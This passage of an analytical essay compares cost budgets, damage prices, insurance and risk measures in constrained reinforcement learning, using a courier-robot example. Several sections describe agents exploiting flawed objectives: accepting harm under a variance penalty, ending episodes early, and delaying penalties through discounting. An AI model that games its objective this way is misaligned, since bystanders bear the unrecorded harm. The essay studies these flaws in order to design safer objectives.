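Even perfect control of the tail limits only recorded cost. As with risk measures on the return, an injury that changes neither G nor C has no weight, whatever the values of α and the budget. This also holds when a program learns the cost signal from people's judgements, as some language models do in training.

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) show in *BCPPO* how much a cost signal can differ from the harms in a task. For a controlled test of rare, large costs, they replaced Safety-Gymnasium's own costs with a formula that charges the robot for the size of its actions and adds a surcharge when its observation vector exceeds a certain length. They logged the original costs but didn't train the agents to reduce them. Across 175 runs on five tasks, no rival method achieved both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR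 than theirs on any task. The formula gives a fair test of how well an algorithm handles the tail of a given cost, but a robot could do well on that test while hitting obstacles that the formula doesn't count.

A limit can also move harm to people whose injuries nobody records. Suppose a third route crosses a schoolyard with no cameras. On this route, the robot always delivers on time but injures a child on 5% of trips. The return is 10 and the recorded cost is 0. Without a limit, the robot is indifferent between the schoolyard and the market. With a budget of 0 on either the average or the tail, it crosses the schoolyard on every delivery, because the detour returns only 9.5. It then injures as many people as it would in the market.

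## Should harm to others have a budget or a price?

Suppose the firm also puts cameras in the schoolyard, so its record includes every injury. The firm could set a budget that caps the harm the robot does on average, or it could charge the robot for each unit of harm and let it weigh the charge against the gain. A charge equal to the loss to the people harmed is a damage price. The courier example treats one unit of harm as offsetting one unit of return, so its damage price is 1.

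A budget for harm implies a shadow price, which depends on what the firm would gain from causing more harm. The damage price depends on what the victims lose, so the two prices can differ widely.

### Deriving the shadow price

Let V(d) be the highest average return the agent can earn with a cost budget of d. The shadow price is the slope of V, meaning the extra return per extra unit of budget. If the courier takes the market on a share p of its deliveries, its average return is 9.5 + 0.5p and its expected cost is 5p. The Lagrangian, which charges λ for each unit of cost above the budget, is then

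$$L(p,\lambda) = 9.5 + 0.5p - \lambda(5p - d) = 9.5 + \lambda d + (0.5 - 5\lambda)\,p.$$

For a fixed λ, the best p is 1 if λ is below 0.1 and 0 if it is above, which gives a best value of

$$g(\lambda) = 9.5 + \lambda d + \max(0,\; 0.5 - 5\lambda).$$

No policy within the budget can earn more than g(λ), because for such a policy the penalty term is zero or a bonus. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on V(d). With d = 1, the lowest of these bounds is 9.6, at λ = 0.1. A courier that takes the market 20% of the time earns 9.6, so the bound is exact.

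When the lowest bound equals the best achievable return, the problem has "zero duality gap". Call the λ that gives the lowest bound λ\*. For any other budget d′,

$$V(d') \le V(d) + \lambda^*(d' - d).$$

Adding one unit of budget raises the return by at most λ\*, and removing one lowers it by at least λ\*. Wherever V has a single slope, that slope is λ\*. For the courier, V(d) is 9.5 + 0.1d up to a budget of 5 and stays at 10 after that, so the shadow price is 0.1 below a budget of 5 and 0 above it.

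Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with some slack (Slater's condition). Their proof uses the fact that for any two policies, there is a third that visits each state and takes each action at a weighted average of their rates, so its return and cost are weighted averages of theirs. V is therefore concave, and together with Slater's condition this implies a zero gap. They also show that with neural networks that can approximate any policy closely, the remaining loss can be made as small as the designer likes.

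A budget of zero fails Slater's condition, which requires a policy with a cost strictly below the budget, because costs are never negative. The courier's duality gap happens to be zero anyway, but every λ from 0.1 upwards gives the same bound, so the multiplier no longer determines a single price.

The best policy may have to be random, as the courier's is. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, Altman established in 1999 that a constrained MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that doesn't change over time but may randomize. If the transition probabilities are known, solving a linear program for how often the agent takes each action in each state gives such a policy.

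### Why the agent spends the whole budget

At the optimum, the shadow price and the unused part of the budget satisfy a condition called complementary slackness:

$$\lambda^*\,(d - \mathbb{E}[C]) = 0.$$

This follows from the Lagrangian, which equals V(d) + λ\*(d − E[C]) at the best policy and λ\*. Because the duality gap is zero, the Lagrangian at λ\* is never more than V(d), so the second term can't be positive. Neither of its factors is negative, so it must be zero.

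The shadow price is therefore positive only if the agent uses its entire budget. With a budget of 7, the courier takes the market every time and does 5 units of expected harm. It gains nothing from the other 2, so the shadow price is zero.

For many budgets, this is what the designer wants. In *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing*, Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2019) study how the payment service Alipay should spend a fixed coupon budget over several days. They prove that spending never rises as the multiplier rises, so they can find the right multiplier by bisection. Alipay has no reason to leave coupon money unspent if spending it raises engagement. But when the budget is measured in injuries, the same condition means the agent injures people up to the limit whenever doing so raises its return.

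The multiplier acts as a price during training, but a designer can't always replace the budget with that price. At a fixed charge of 0.1 per unit, the courier scores 9.5 on either route, so it may take the market route any fraction of the time, from never to always. Only taking it 20% of the time uses the budget exactly.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third. The best policy chooses at random between the two moves open to it at each step, and no fixed weighting of the rewards reliably produces that policy. The paper's solution is to keep adjusting the multiplier after training, while the agent works, and to feed the multiplier's current value to the policy. Under the paper's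 assumptions, the agent then meets every requirement in the long run, and its average reward falls short of the best by an amount that shrinks with the step size of the adjustments. The courier's charge would keep fluctuating around 0.1, as it does in training. The firm would be using a price that it kept changing to hit a chosen quantity of harm.

### The same route under a budget and a charge

With a budget of 1, the courier can always take the route through the market on one trip in five. If the detour's mean return is m, the shadow price is (10 − m)/5. Traffic on the detour can therefore change the shadow price without changing the expected harm to the bystander. In this table, "net value" is the average return minus the expected harm.

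| Detour's mean return | Shadow price, budget of 1 | Net value, budget of 1 | Route chosen at a damage price of 1 | Net value, damage price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 0.1 | 8.6 | Detour | 9.5 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 7.4 | Detour | 8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 4.2 | Market | 5 |

In the first row, the courier gains 0.1 for each unit of harm it does. If it were charged the damage price, the market would be worth only 5 to it, so it would always take the detour. When the detour's mean return falls to 8, the shadow price quadruples, although the harm of an injury hasn't changed.

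The last row is a harder case for anyone who prefers a price. When the detour returns only 4, a courier that pays the damage price goes through the market on every trip and injures somebody on one trip in twenty. Under the budget, it still goes through the market on only one trip in five and injures somebody on one trip in a hundred. By the example's accounting, the price gives the better result, because the firm gains 6 per trip and the bystander loses 5. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether one person's gain can make up for another person's injury.

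### Taxes and bargains

The idea of charging for harm goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. A Pigovian tax equals the damage an activity does to others, so whoever decides on the activity bears its full cost. A carbon tax is the usual modern example. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) describes the view most economists had taken from Pigou, that a factory owner whose smoke harms the neighbours should be liable for the damage.

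Coase objected that this view treats the harm as running in only one direction. "To avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A," he wrote, and the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. If the courier is carrying insulin, a late delivery may hurt a patient.

He also considered what happens when the parties can bargain at no cost. Who has the right to decide whether the robot uses the market then affects who pays, but not which route it takes. Suppose the courier firm has the right to use the market. The people there would pay up to 5 per trip to avoid the expected harm, and the firm would accept anything above 0.5 to take the detour, so they would agree on the detour. If the people in the market had the right to keep the robot out, the firm would have to offer them at least 5 for a route that gains it only 0.5, so it would again take the detour. With the detour's mean return at 4,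 the robot would go through the market whoever held the right.

Bargaining usually has transaction costs, though, which are the costs of finding the other party, negotiating and enforcing a deal. *The Problem of Social Cost* is often remembered for the case without them, but *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* argues that its later sections make sense only in a world full of them. These costs are prohibitive for the courier's victims because nobody knows in advance which passer-by the robot will hit, and the people in the market change from hour to hour.

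### When a quantity is safer than a price

A regulator with perfect information could use either a price or a quantity and get the same result. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) shows that the difference comes from uncertainty. If the regulator fixes a price, it doesn't know how much harm the firm will do. If it fixes a quantity, it doesn't know how much compliance will cost the firm. Either choice will usually miss the best outcome somewhat, and the better one is whichever comes closer.

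A numerical example shows how the choice between a price and a cap depends on the damage. Suppose the regulator estimates that the first unit of harm saves a firm about 10, and each further unit saves it 1 less, but the true figure for the first unit is equally likely to be 12 or 8. The regulator can either charge 7.5 per unit or cap the harm at 2.5 units, which would have the same effect if the estimate of 10 were right. The damage may rise steeply, so that the next unit costs three times the number of units already done, or it may stay flat at 7.5 per unit.

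| Saving from the first unit | Harm at a charge of 7.5 | Harm under a cap of 2.5 | Best amount, steep damage | Best amount, flat damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

With flat damage, the charge leads to exactly the best amount of harm, while the cap loses 2 units of value on average. With steep damage, the best amount hardly changes, but harm under the charge ranges from 0.5 to 4.5. The charge then loses 4.5 units of value on average, compared with 0.5 for the cap. When savings and damage both follow straight lines like these, the cap is better if damage rises faster than the firm's savings fall.

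Weitzman gives the example of a rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply aircraft would be inefficient, because some could do it more cheaply than others. But offering a price and waiting to see how many planes arrived would be worse, since too few would mean disaster.

The courier's injuries do flat damage, because each one adds 100 to the total however many there are. Damage would rise steeply if the town had only two ambulances and injuries tended to happen close together, since the third victim would wait much longer than the first. The case for a cap would then be stronger.

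### A tax that a program learns

A designer who wants to charge for harm must find the right charge in every situation. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, train a program to do this for a group of agents that each pursue their own reward. They define an externality as an effect of one agent's actions on others that the agent's own reward doesn't reflect. To measure it, they take the total future reward of all agents when everyone acts for the best and subtract the total when agent i does something else:

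$$E^i = Q^*(s, \mathbf{a}^*) - Q(s, \mathbf{a}^*_{-i}, a_i).$$

A central "tax planner" observes the whole environment and every agent's action. At each step it taxes a share θ of each agent's reward and gives agent i a share δ of the proceeds, so the agent's reward changes by

$$-\theta_i r_i + \delta_i \sum_j \theta_j r_j.$$

The planner is itself a reinforcement learning agent, and its reward is the sum of everyone's rewards.

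The formula for E^i differs slightly from the textbook tax because its totals include agent i's own gain. Suppose the bystander is a second agent in the courier's world and the detour returns 7. The market is worth 10 to the firm and causes the bystander a loss of 5, for a total of 5, so E^i is 7 − 5 = 2. A charge of 2 leaves the market worth 8 to the firm, which would still choose it over the detour, even though the detour has the higher total. A charge of 5, equal to the bystander's loss, would send the robot by the detour. The planner may avoid this error in practice, since it learns its rates by maximizing total reward rather than by applying the formula. Hua and colleagues prove that the best planner's tax is "qualitatively equivalent" to the optimal one, but their proof ignores how the agents influence one another.

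The method was tested in two games. In Escape Room, an agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent who pulls it loses 1. Ordinary self-interested learners failed completely. With the tax, groups of two and three agents quickly reached the highest possible total reward. LIO, an earlier method in which agents learn to reward one another, came close but was less stable.

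In Cleanup, agents earn 1 for each apple they pick, but apples stop growing if nobody clears the waste, and clearing it earns nothing. With two agents, the taxed group came close to the best total on both a small and a larger map, although several other methods also did well on the small one. The method also worked with five agents on a much larger map. In one of those five-agent runs, two agents picked apples full time and paid heavy taxes, one cleaned full time and relied on allowances, and two did both jobs.

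These results show that a program can find useful charges without anyone setting them by hand, at least in small games. They don't solve the problem of omitted harm, because the planner adds up only the rewards of the agents in the game. If dirty water also poisoned a downstream village with no agent in the game, the planner would not count that damage when setting taxes. Hua and colleagues name central control as the method's main limitation and hope to develop a decentralized version.

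### Bargaining between learners

Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, ask whether Coase's bargain still works when neither party knows its own interests at the start. In each round, each of two players chooses an action from the same list. The upstream player's reward depends only on its own action, while the downstream player's depends on both, as when one firm's pollution reduces another's output. Both players learn the average rewards by trial and error.

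Without payments, both players can learn to do well individually while their combined result is poor. If the upstream player's favourite action isn't the best one for the pair, their combined loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

In the bargaining version, the downstream player can offer the upstream player a payment for taking a particular action. The payment must at least cover what the upstream player would give up by taking that action. The BELGIC algorithm estimates this minimum by holding an offer constant for many rounds, checking how often the upstream player accepts, and then raising or lowering it. Once it has an estimate for every action, it adds a small margin and uses a standard learning method to find the action that is best for the downstream player after payment. Because the downstream player pays only for what the upstream player gives up, it keeps the rest of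 the joint gain, so the action that is best for it is also best for the pair. Their average combined loss per round shrinks towards zero.

In a simulation with ten actions and five million rounds, an output of 5 was best for the upstream firm alone, and 8 was best for the two firms together. With payments, the upstream firm moved to 8. The downstream firm was paying for more output, so the simulation tested an external benefit rather than a harm. The proof covers harms too, and Scheid and colleagues show that the method also works if the other player holds the right.

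The downstream player learns how harmful an action is by suffering it, which victims of a dangerous agent would find hard to accept. The learning is also slow. The search for the right payments could take about 450 million rounds out of a billion, given ten actions and the settings Scheid and colleagues use for one of their main bounds. The theory also covers only two players. Scheid and colleagues cite a Danish case in which waterworks could pay farmers to pollute less, but bargaining failed to produce the efficient result. The researchers who studied it blamed transaction costs, imperfect information and people who didn't simply maximize their gains. BELGIC addresses only the imperfect information.

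### Who chooses the number, and who gets the money?

In experiments, the designer usually chooses the budget. A maximum rate of violations is easy to state and check, and nobody has to put a value on an injury. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, trained one policy to pursue the task and another to edit its unsafe actions, aiming for no more than one violation in 2,000 steps. On some tasks, this rate was up to 200 times lower than that of an unconstrained agent with a similar task reward. But the agents had to learn from experience which states were unsafe, so they could meet the target only after many violations.

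A budget still implies a value for harm, which is its shadow price. A firm that gives its courier a budget of 1 when the shadow price is 0.1 accepts a unit of harm to somebody else for a tenth of a unit of gain. Judged by the damage price, the budget is too loose if the shadow price is lower and too tight if it is higher. Weitzman likewise points out that a regulator needs exactly the same information to choose the right price as to choose the right quantity.

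It also matters who sets the budget or price. Weitzman suggests that an agency able to change prices would be more flexible than a legislature that sets quantities, but might give in more easily to special interests. A courier firm that makes the choice itself has an interest in a generous budget or a low charge. Both tools also require a record of the harm. When mines pollute nearby waterways, Weitzman notes, it may be impossible to measure what seeps into the ground, but it is fairly simple to check that the mine has installed the right equipment. A firm that couldn't detect injuries might likewise do better to impose a speed limit in the market.

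Neither a budget nor a tax compensates the injured bystander, because a budget involves no payment and a Pigovian tax normally goes to the government. LOPT's planner pays its allowances to agents whose behaviour helps the group, whether or not anyone has harmed them. Under liability, the injurer would pay the victim directly. In a Coasean bargain, victims receive money only if they have the right not to be harmed, and otherwise they pay the injurer to stop.

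A defender of taxes could reply that deterrence depends on what the firm pays, not on who receives it, as long as the firm can pay in full. Full compensation might even make people less careful about keeping out of the robot's way. This reply is reasonable if the aim is the right number of injuries. But the tax does not help the injured person, and a firm that wanted to do so would need a separate fund.

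### Many agents with a budget each

If a thousand couriers each have a budget of 1 and make one delivery a day, together they injure about ten people a day while each stays within its budget. A second thousand would double the injuries, still without a breach, because no budget limits the total across robots.

A city could instead set one cap, divide it among the robots, and perhaps let them trade their shares. Suppose two couriers each have a budget of 1, and their detours are worth 9.5 and 8. Their shadow prices are then 0.1 and 0.4. If the first sells its budget to the second, their combined average return rises from 18 to 18.3 and their total expected harm stays at 2.

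But if the couriers work in different neighbourhoods, the second neighbourhood now bears all the harm. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis to this case and finds that fixed quantities can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. If the benefits of reducing harm in one neighbourhood don't depend on what happens in the other, trading is never the most efficient of the three tools.

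With a damage price, the robots don't need to trade, because each faces the same charge, and in this example both would take the detour. The price also doesn't depend on the number of robots, as long as each injury does the same amount of harm. If ambulances were running short, the charge would have to rise with the number of robots on the streets, and someone would have to keep updating it.

### Is a budget a licence to injure?

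A courier with a budget of 1 may injure one person in every hundred deliveries, and by complementary slackness it will do so whenever that is more profitable. To a bystander, this looks like permission to injure people. A limit on the tail of the cost also gives permission, but for less harm. A price on damage is open to a similar complaint, because a firm that gains enough from harm can buy as much of it as it likes.

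Every useful machine carries some risk, so a society that allows delivery robots has already accepted a harm budget above zero. Even the detour would injure somebody eventually, so a strict budget of zero would keep the robot in its depot. This justifies tolerating accidents that the firm can't reasonably prevent, but the courier's budget also permits avoidable danger. On one trip in five, the robot takes a dangerous route when a safer one is available, and it gains only half a unit of return.

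A designer can remove this permission by using both tools together, charging the damage price and also capping the total:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[G] - \mathbb{E}[C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

When the detour's mean return is 9.5 or 8, the charge alone keeps the courier out of the market, so its budget goes unused and the shadow price is zero. When the detour's mean return is 4, the charge no longer deters the courier, but a budget of 1 still limits it to crossing the market on one trip in five. The combined rule then gives a net value of 4.2 per trip, against 5 for the charge alone. The firm and the bystander together give up 0.8 per trip to keep injuries at one in a hundred trips instead of five.

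## If the agent is charged for harm, does risk aversion weigh the charge correctly?

With a damage price of 1, a courier that maximizes its average return loses 5 units of expected reward on each trip through the market, which equals the bystander's expected loss. A risk-averse courier faces the same charge, but its objective gives some outcomes more weight. If the harm happens when the courier is otherwise doing well, the charge may count for little or nothing, and under a variance penalty the charge can raise the courier's score.

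### The weight of a small charge

Suppose outcome i has probability p_i and return G_i, and the designer subtracts a small charge ε from the return in that outcome alone. The score changes by about −w_i p_i ε, where w_i is the weight the objective gives to the charge. If the charge equals the damage, the correct weight is 1, because a weight of 1 counts the harm at its expected value.

We can find the weight by differentiating the score with respect to G_i and dividing by p_i. The mean has a weight of 1 everywhere. For the entropic measure, which expresses exponential utility in units of return, and for the variance penalty, the weights are

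$$w_i^{\text{exp}} = \frac{e^{-\beta G_i}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta G}]}, \qquad w_i^{\text{var}} = 1 - 2\kappa\,(G_i - \mathbb{E}[G]).$$

The first shrinks exponentially as the return rises. The second falls linearly and becomes negative once the return exceeds its mean by more than 1/(2κ). *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives the same expression for investors, with θ in place of 2κ.

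CVaR averages the worst fraction α of outcomes, so it gives outcomes a weight of 1/α inside that fraction and 0 outside it. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) gives an example of a plan that returns 40 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise. Its CVaR at 10% is −100. Successful runs fall outside the worst 10%, so a designer could charge the plan up to 140 on each of them, an average of 126 per run, without changing its CVaR.

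Under all four objectives, the weights average 1 across outcomes, because subtracting a constant from every return lowers the score by that constant. So if some outcomes have a weight above 1, others must have a weight below 1. Only the mean gives every charge a weight of 1.

The problem is mild if harm is as likely on the agent's good runs as on its bad ones, because small charges then get an average weight of 1. But if the agent earns its best returns by taking dangerous shortcuts, most of the charges fall on high-return runs, where the weight is low.

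### A charge on the best of three outcomes

Suppose an agent's return is 0, 10 or 20, with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Return | Weight under the mean | CVaR at 10% | Exponential utility, β = 0.2 | Variance penalty, κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 4.76 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | −1 |

Suppose the agent does 5 units of harm in one of the two extreme outcomes and is charged 5 for it. The victim's expected loss is 0.5 whichever outcome it is.

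| Objective | Score with no charge | Change if the charge falls on the best outcome | Change if it falls on the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| CVaR at 10% | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Exponential utility, in units of return | 7.80 | −0.07 | −2.99 |
| Variance penalty | 8 | +0.275 | −1.725 |

With the charge on the best outcome, the returns are 0, 10 and 15. The mean falls to 9.5, but the variance falls from 20 to 12.25, so the variance-penalized score rises from 8 to 9.5 − 1.225 = 8.275. The agent would therefore rather do the harm and be charged than do no harm, even though the harm brings it nothing else. For a charge of size c on the best outcome, the score is 8 + 0.1c − 0.009c², so any charge below about 11 raises the score.

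Economists call this defect a lack of monotonicity. It also explains why a strong enough variance penalty makes an agent choose a sure 5 over an even chance of 5 or 15.

Learning agents can behave this way too. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, penalized the variance of each step's reward rather than of the total return. Their agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal worth 35, losing 1 per step and moving at random on 8% of steps. At moderate levels of risk aversion, it arrived next to the goal and then made two needless moves before collecting the 35. Random moves delayed the agent on many runs, so an early 35 would have counted as a large deviation from the average reward at that step.

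*Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also works step by step, replacing each reward r with r − λr² + 2λry, where y is a number the algorithm adjusts towards the average reward. A small charge then has a weight of 1 − 2λ(r − y), which is negative on any step with a high enough reward. *An Alternative to Variance* (2023) reports that in its experiments, a similar change to the rewards kept agents from reaching the goal.

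The defect doesn't always show up in practice. Cacciamani and colleagues found the needless moves by solving the problem exactly, and their neural-network method had difficulty finding such small improvements. So a trained agent may fail to exploit a flaw in its objective, but a designer could hardly rely on that.

### When the charge is large

CVaR gives the charge of 5 no weight because a return of 15 is still far above the worst 10% of outcomes. A charge of more than 20 would push the best outcome below 0 and make it the worst. Each unit of charge beyond 20 then lowers the score by a full unit, although it lowers the expected return by only 0.1. A charge of 25 lowers the score by 5, while the expected charge is 2.5. In this example, CVaR therefore undercounts charges below about 22 and overcounts larger ones.

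The courier's charge is large. An injury cuts the return from 10 to −90, so the CVaR at 5% is −90 for the market route and 0 for the detour. The cautious robot takes the detour, which is the right choice when the detour averages 9.5. But it would also take the detour if 60% of deliveries that way were late, when the detour would average only 4 and the market route averages 5 with the harm counted.

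Large charges thus make a risk-averse agent careful about others, perhaps too careful, as long as the agent really pays them.

### When the agent can't pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that cause more damage than they can pay for. An injurer with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because it loses everything in both cases.

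In his model, an injurer chooses a level of care x, which costs x and leaves a probability p(x) of an accident with damage ℓ. The best level for society minimizes

$$x + p(x)\,\ell.$$

If the injurer is risk-neutral and has assets y below ℓ, it instead minimizes x + p(x)y. It therefore takes too little care, and under strict liability it takes none if its assets are low enough. It may also take up activities that do more harm than good. One of Shavell's examples is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

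Risk aversion has the opposite effect. Shavell expects a risk-averse injurer who could pay for all the damage to take more care than is optimal, as the CVaR courier does. A low enough limit on assets outweighs this, because even a very cautious injurer can't lose more money than it has.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where an injurer who takes due care owes nothing. Due care removes the liability instead of just making it less likely, so some injurers with limited assets take the right level of care under negligence when they would take too little under strict liability. MacMinn (2002) replies in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that the comparison between the two rules also depends on the injurer's risk aversion and on whether care costs money.

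Training can limit how much a reinforcement learning agent can lose, much as a person's assets limit how much they can lose. One common limit comes from ending the episode. In *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021), a simulated walking robot receives a positive reward while its state stays within set bounds, and the episode ends early if it leaves them. Since no reward is negative, the robot can lose only its future rewards by failing. These rewards are its assets, and they shrink as the episode goes on. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and gives a reward of about 1 per step, the robot loses about 990 if an accident ends the episode at step 10, but only about 10 if the same accident happens at step 990.

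Ending the episode also cancels any charges that would have come later. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) penalizes contacts with a robot's knees and shanks as collisions, but treats contact with its base as a crash and resets the episode. If a designer added a charge to this scheme that arrived only after an injury report, the episode could reset first and the agent would never receive the charge.

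Cacciamani and colleagues saw agents end episodes early to escape uncertainty. In their grid, each step carried a penalty of 1 and an episode could last up to 35 steps, but entering certain cells ended it with a penalty of 35. The most risk-averse agents headed straight for one of these cells. Wandering safely along the edges would usually have led to a total penalty of 35 as well, but random moves might have made it worse. If these cells had represented bystanders and the 35 their injuries, the agents would have hit someone even though they were charged in full for the harm.

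A second limit is clipping, in which some training programs force every reward into a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, to keep learning stable. A charge of 100 then counts the same as a charge of 1. Clipping usually applies to each step separately, so a designer could in principle spread the charge of 100 over a hundred steps, at 1 per step, provided the episode lasted long enough and the agent earned no other reward on those steps.

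### A floor under the courier's return

Suppose the courier's training program subtracts the damage charge from its return, but then replaces any return below 0 with 0. After an injury, the return should be 10 − 100 = −90, but the program records 0.

| Route | Probability | Return after the charge | Return with a floor at 0 | Harm to the bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.95 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
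| Market | 0.05 | −90 | 0 | 100 |
| Detour | 0.95 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both routes now return 10 with probability 0.95 and 0 with probability 0.05. An agent using any law-invariant risk measure is therefore indifferent between them, however risk-averse it is. It treats an injured bystander the same as a late parcel because both outcomes return 0. If the chance of a late delivery by the detour rose from 0.05 to 0.06, an agent using the mean, a variance penalty or exponential utility would choose the market, and one using CVaR at 5% would still be indifferent.

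Lowering the floor helps, but it may have to go much lower. If the detour averaged only 8, a risk-neutral courier would still prefer the market unless the floor was below −30. Designers often lower the floor by attaching a large penalty to the end of an episode. *Whleaper* (2025), for example, gives termination a large negative value when training a two-legged wheeled robot. The penalty is meant to make the robot learn to balance sooner, so its size is unrelated to the harm a fall might do to somebody else.

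### Fixing the weights

A designer could replace the variance penalty with a monotone version, which never rewards an agent for losing return. The standard monotone version ignores the part of a very high return that would lower the score. In the three-outcome example, it caps returns at about 14.4. The charge of 5 reduces the best return from 20 to 15, which is still above the cap, so the score is 8.28 with or without the charge. The agent therefore no longer gains by doing the harm, but still has no reason to avoid it.

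Wang and colleagues therefore propose a strictly monotone version, in which the designer sets a positive minimum weight ζ for every outcome. With ζ = 0.5, the charge of 5 lowers the score by 0.25, which is half the expected charge. Raising ζ to 1 would restore the full weight, but then every weight would have to equal 1 and the agent would maximize the mean.

Mixing CVaR with the mean, as Théate and Ernst do, has a similar effect. If the mean gets a weight of 0.75 and CVaR at 10% gets 0.25, a charge outside the tail has a weight of 0.75 and one inside it has a weight of 0.75 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25. Mirzanejad and colleagues use a family of measures that weight outcomes by rank and can give every rank some weight. One of their settings gives the best outcome in the example a weight of 0.1, so the charge of 5 lowers the agent's objective by 0.05.

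None of these measures helps the courier with a floor at 0, because they are all law-invariant.

### Charging before the harm

Charging the agent before any harm occurs avoids the floor. Suppose we charge the robot 5, the expected harm, whenever it enters the market, and nothing more if it injures somebody. The market route then returns 5 for certain, well above the floor. The charge also has exactly the right weight under every measure, because it lowers all of the market's outcomes equally.

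But a robot can weigh the charge correctly and still make the wrong choice. Robots that use the mean, or the variance penalty and exponential utility at their earlier settings, still avoid the market. Under CVaR at 5%, the detour scores 0 and the market scores 5, so that robot goes through the market and pays the toll, as it did when the city's toll was 1. It avoided the market when it had to pay 100 after each injury, because its own return then depended on whether an injury occurred. The toll removes that uncertainty, so only late deliveries still make its return uncertain.

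The timing of the charge also matters if the agent discounts later rewards. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) points out that a walking robot trained with discounting gains by delaying its penalties as long as possible. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a charge that arrives 100 steps after the harm counts for only about 37% of its size.

Insurance is the usual way to charge people before an accident. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) describes a person with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million in damage. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000. The law usually has to require cover because people with few assets gain little from buying it. In the 1986 example, 70% of the premium for $100,000 of cover would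 pay for losses that an injurer with $30,000 would never have borne.

How well this works depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the insured person is. If it can, it charges careful people a lower premium. The person with $500,000 of cover then gains $500 by cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point, compared with $100 for an uninsured person. If it can't, compulsory insurance may lead to less care than no insurance. For example, if an insurer paid for every injury the courier caused and charged the same premium on both routes, the market would return 10 minus the premium every time and the detour would average 9.5 minus the premium. The robot would choose the market under every measure, whereas without insurance the floor made it indifferent.

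Compulsory insurance can also keep out people whose activity is worth more than the harm it does but who can't afford the premium, so Shavell concludes that it may be best to require less than full cover. He compares compulsory insurance with a rule that lets only people with enough assets take part. This rule doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to be careful, but it excludes more people. The equivalent for a robot would be to allow it into the market only when it had saved enough reward to cover the charge for an injury.

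### Keeping harm out of the return

A constraint on recorded cost avoids both the uneven weights and the floor, because the harm never enters the return. An injury adds 100 to C whether the robot's return is high or low, and a floor under G has no effect on C. With a cost budget of 0, even the CVaR robot that would accept the toll takes the detour. If the designer limits the tail of C instead of its average, the extra weight goes to the cases where people suffer most, rather than to those where the robot's return is lowest.

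The code can still undo this protection. If a program subtracts the multiplier's penalty from the reward and then clips the result to between −1 and 1, the agent again faces the same penalty for a harm of 100 as for a much smaller one. An episode can also end before all the harm is recorded, so a designer who wants the full harm to count has to record all of it when the injury happens.

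## Should the agent be risk-averse about everyone's outcomes?

When a designer limits the tail of the recorded cost C, the program first adds up everybody's harm and then averages the worst cases. It could instead measure each person's risk separately and then combine the results. The order makes no difference when there is only one bystander, but with a hundred it can change which plan the agent chooses.

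### Three risks with the same expected loss

Suppose an agent must expose 100 people to one of three risks. Under the shared risk, all 100 people lose 1 unit each with probability 0.05, and otherwise nobody loses anything. Under the scattered risk, each person loses 1 unit with probability 0.05, independently of the others. Under the concentrated risk, one person, known in advance, loses 100 units with probability 0.05. The expected total loss is 5 units in all three cases.

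| Risk | CVaR at 5% of the total loss | Sum of individual CVaRs | Highest expected loss of any one person | Expected loss of whoever loses most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 100 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Scattered | 9.9 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Concentrated | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |

Under the shared and scattered risks, each person's worst 5% of cases are exactly those in which they lose 1, so everybody has a CVaR of 1. Under the concentrated risk, one person has a CVaR of 100 and the other 99 have a CVaR of zero.

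The CVaR of the total is much lower for the scattered risk because large numbers of independent losses rarely occur together. Ten or more people lose in only about 3% of cases. An investor with a hundred small holdings would be right to value this, because the same person owns them all. Here, the people who lose gain nothing when others avoid a loss. Under the scattered risk, somebody loses in more than 99% of cases, compared with 5% under the shared risk.

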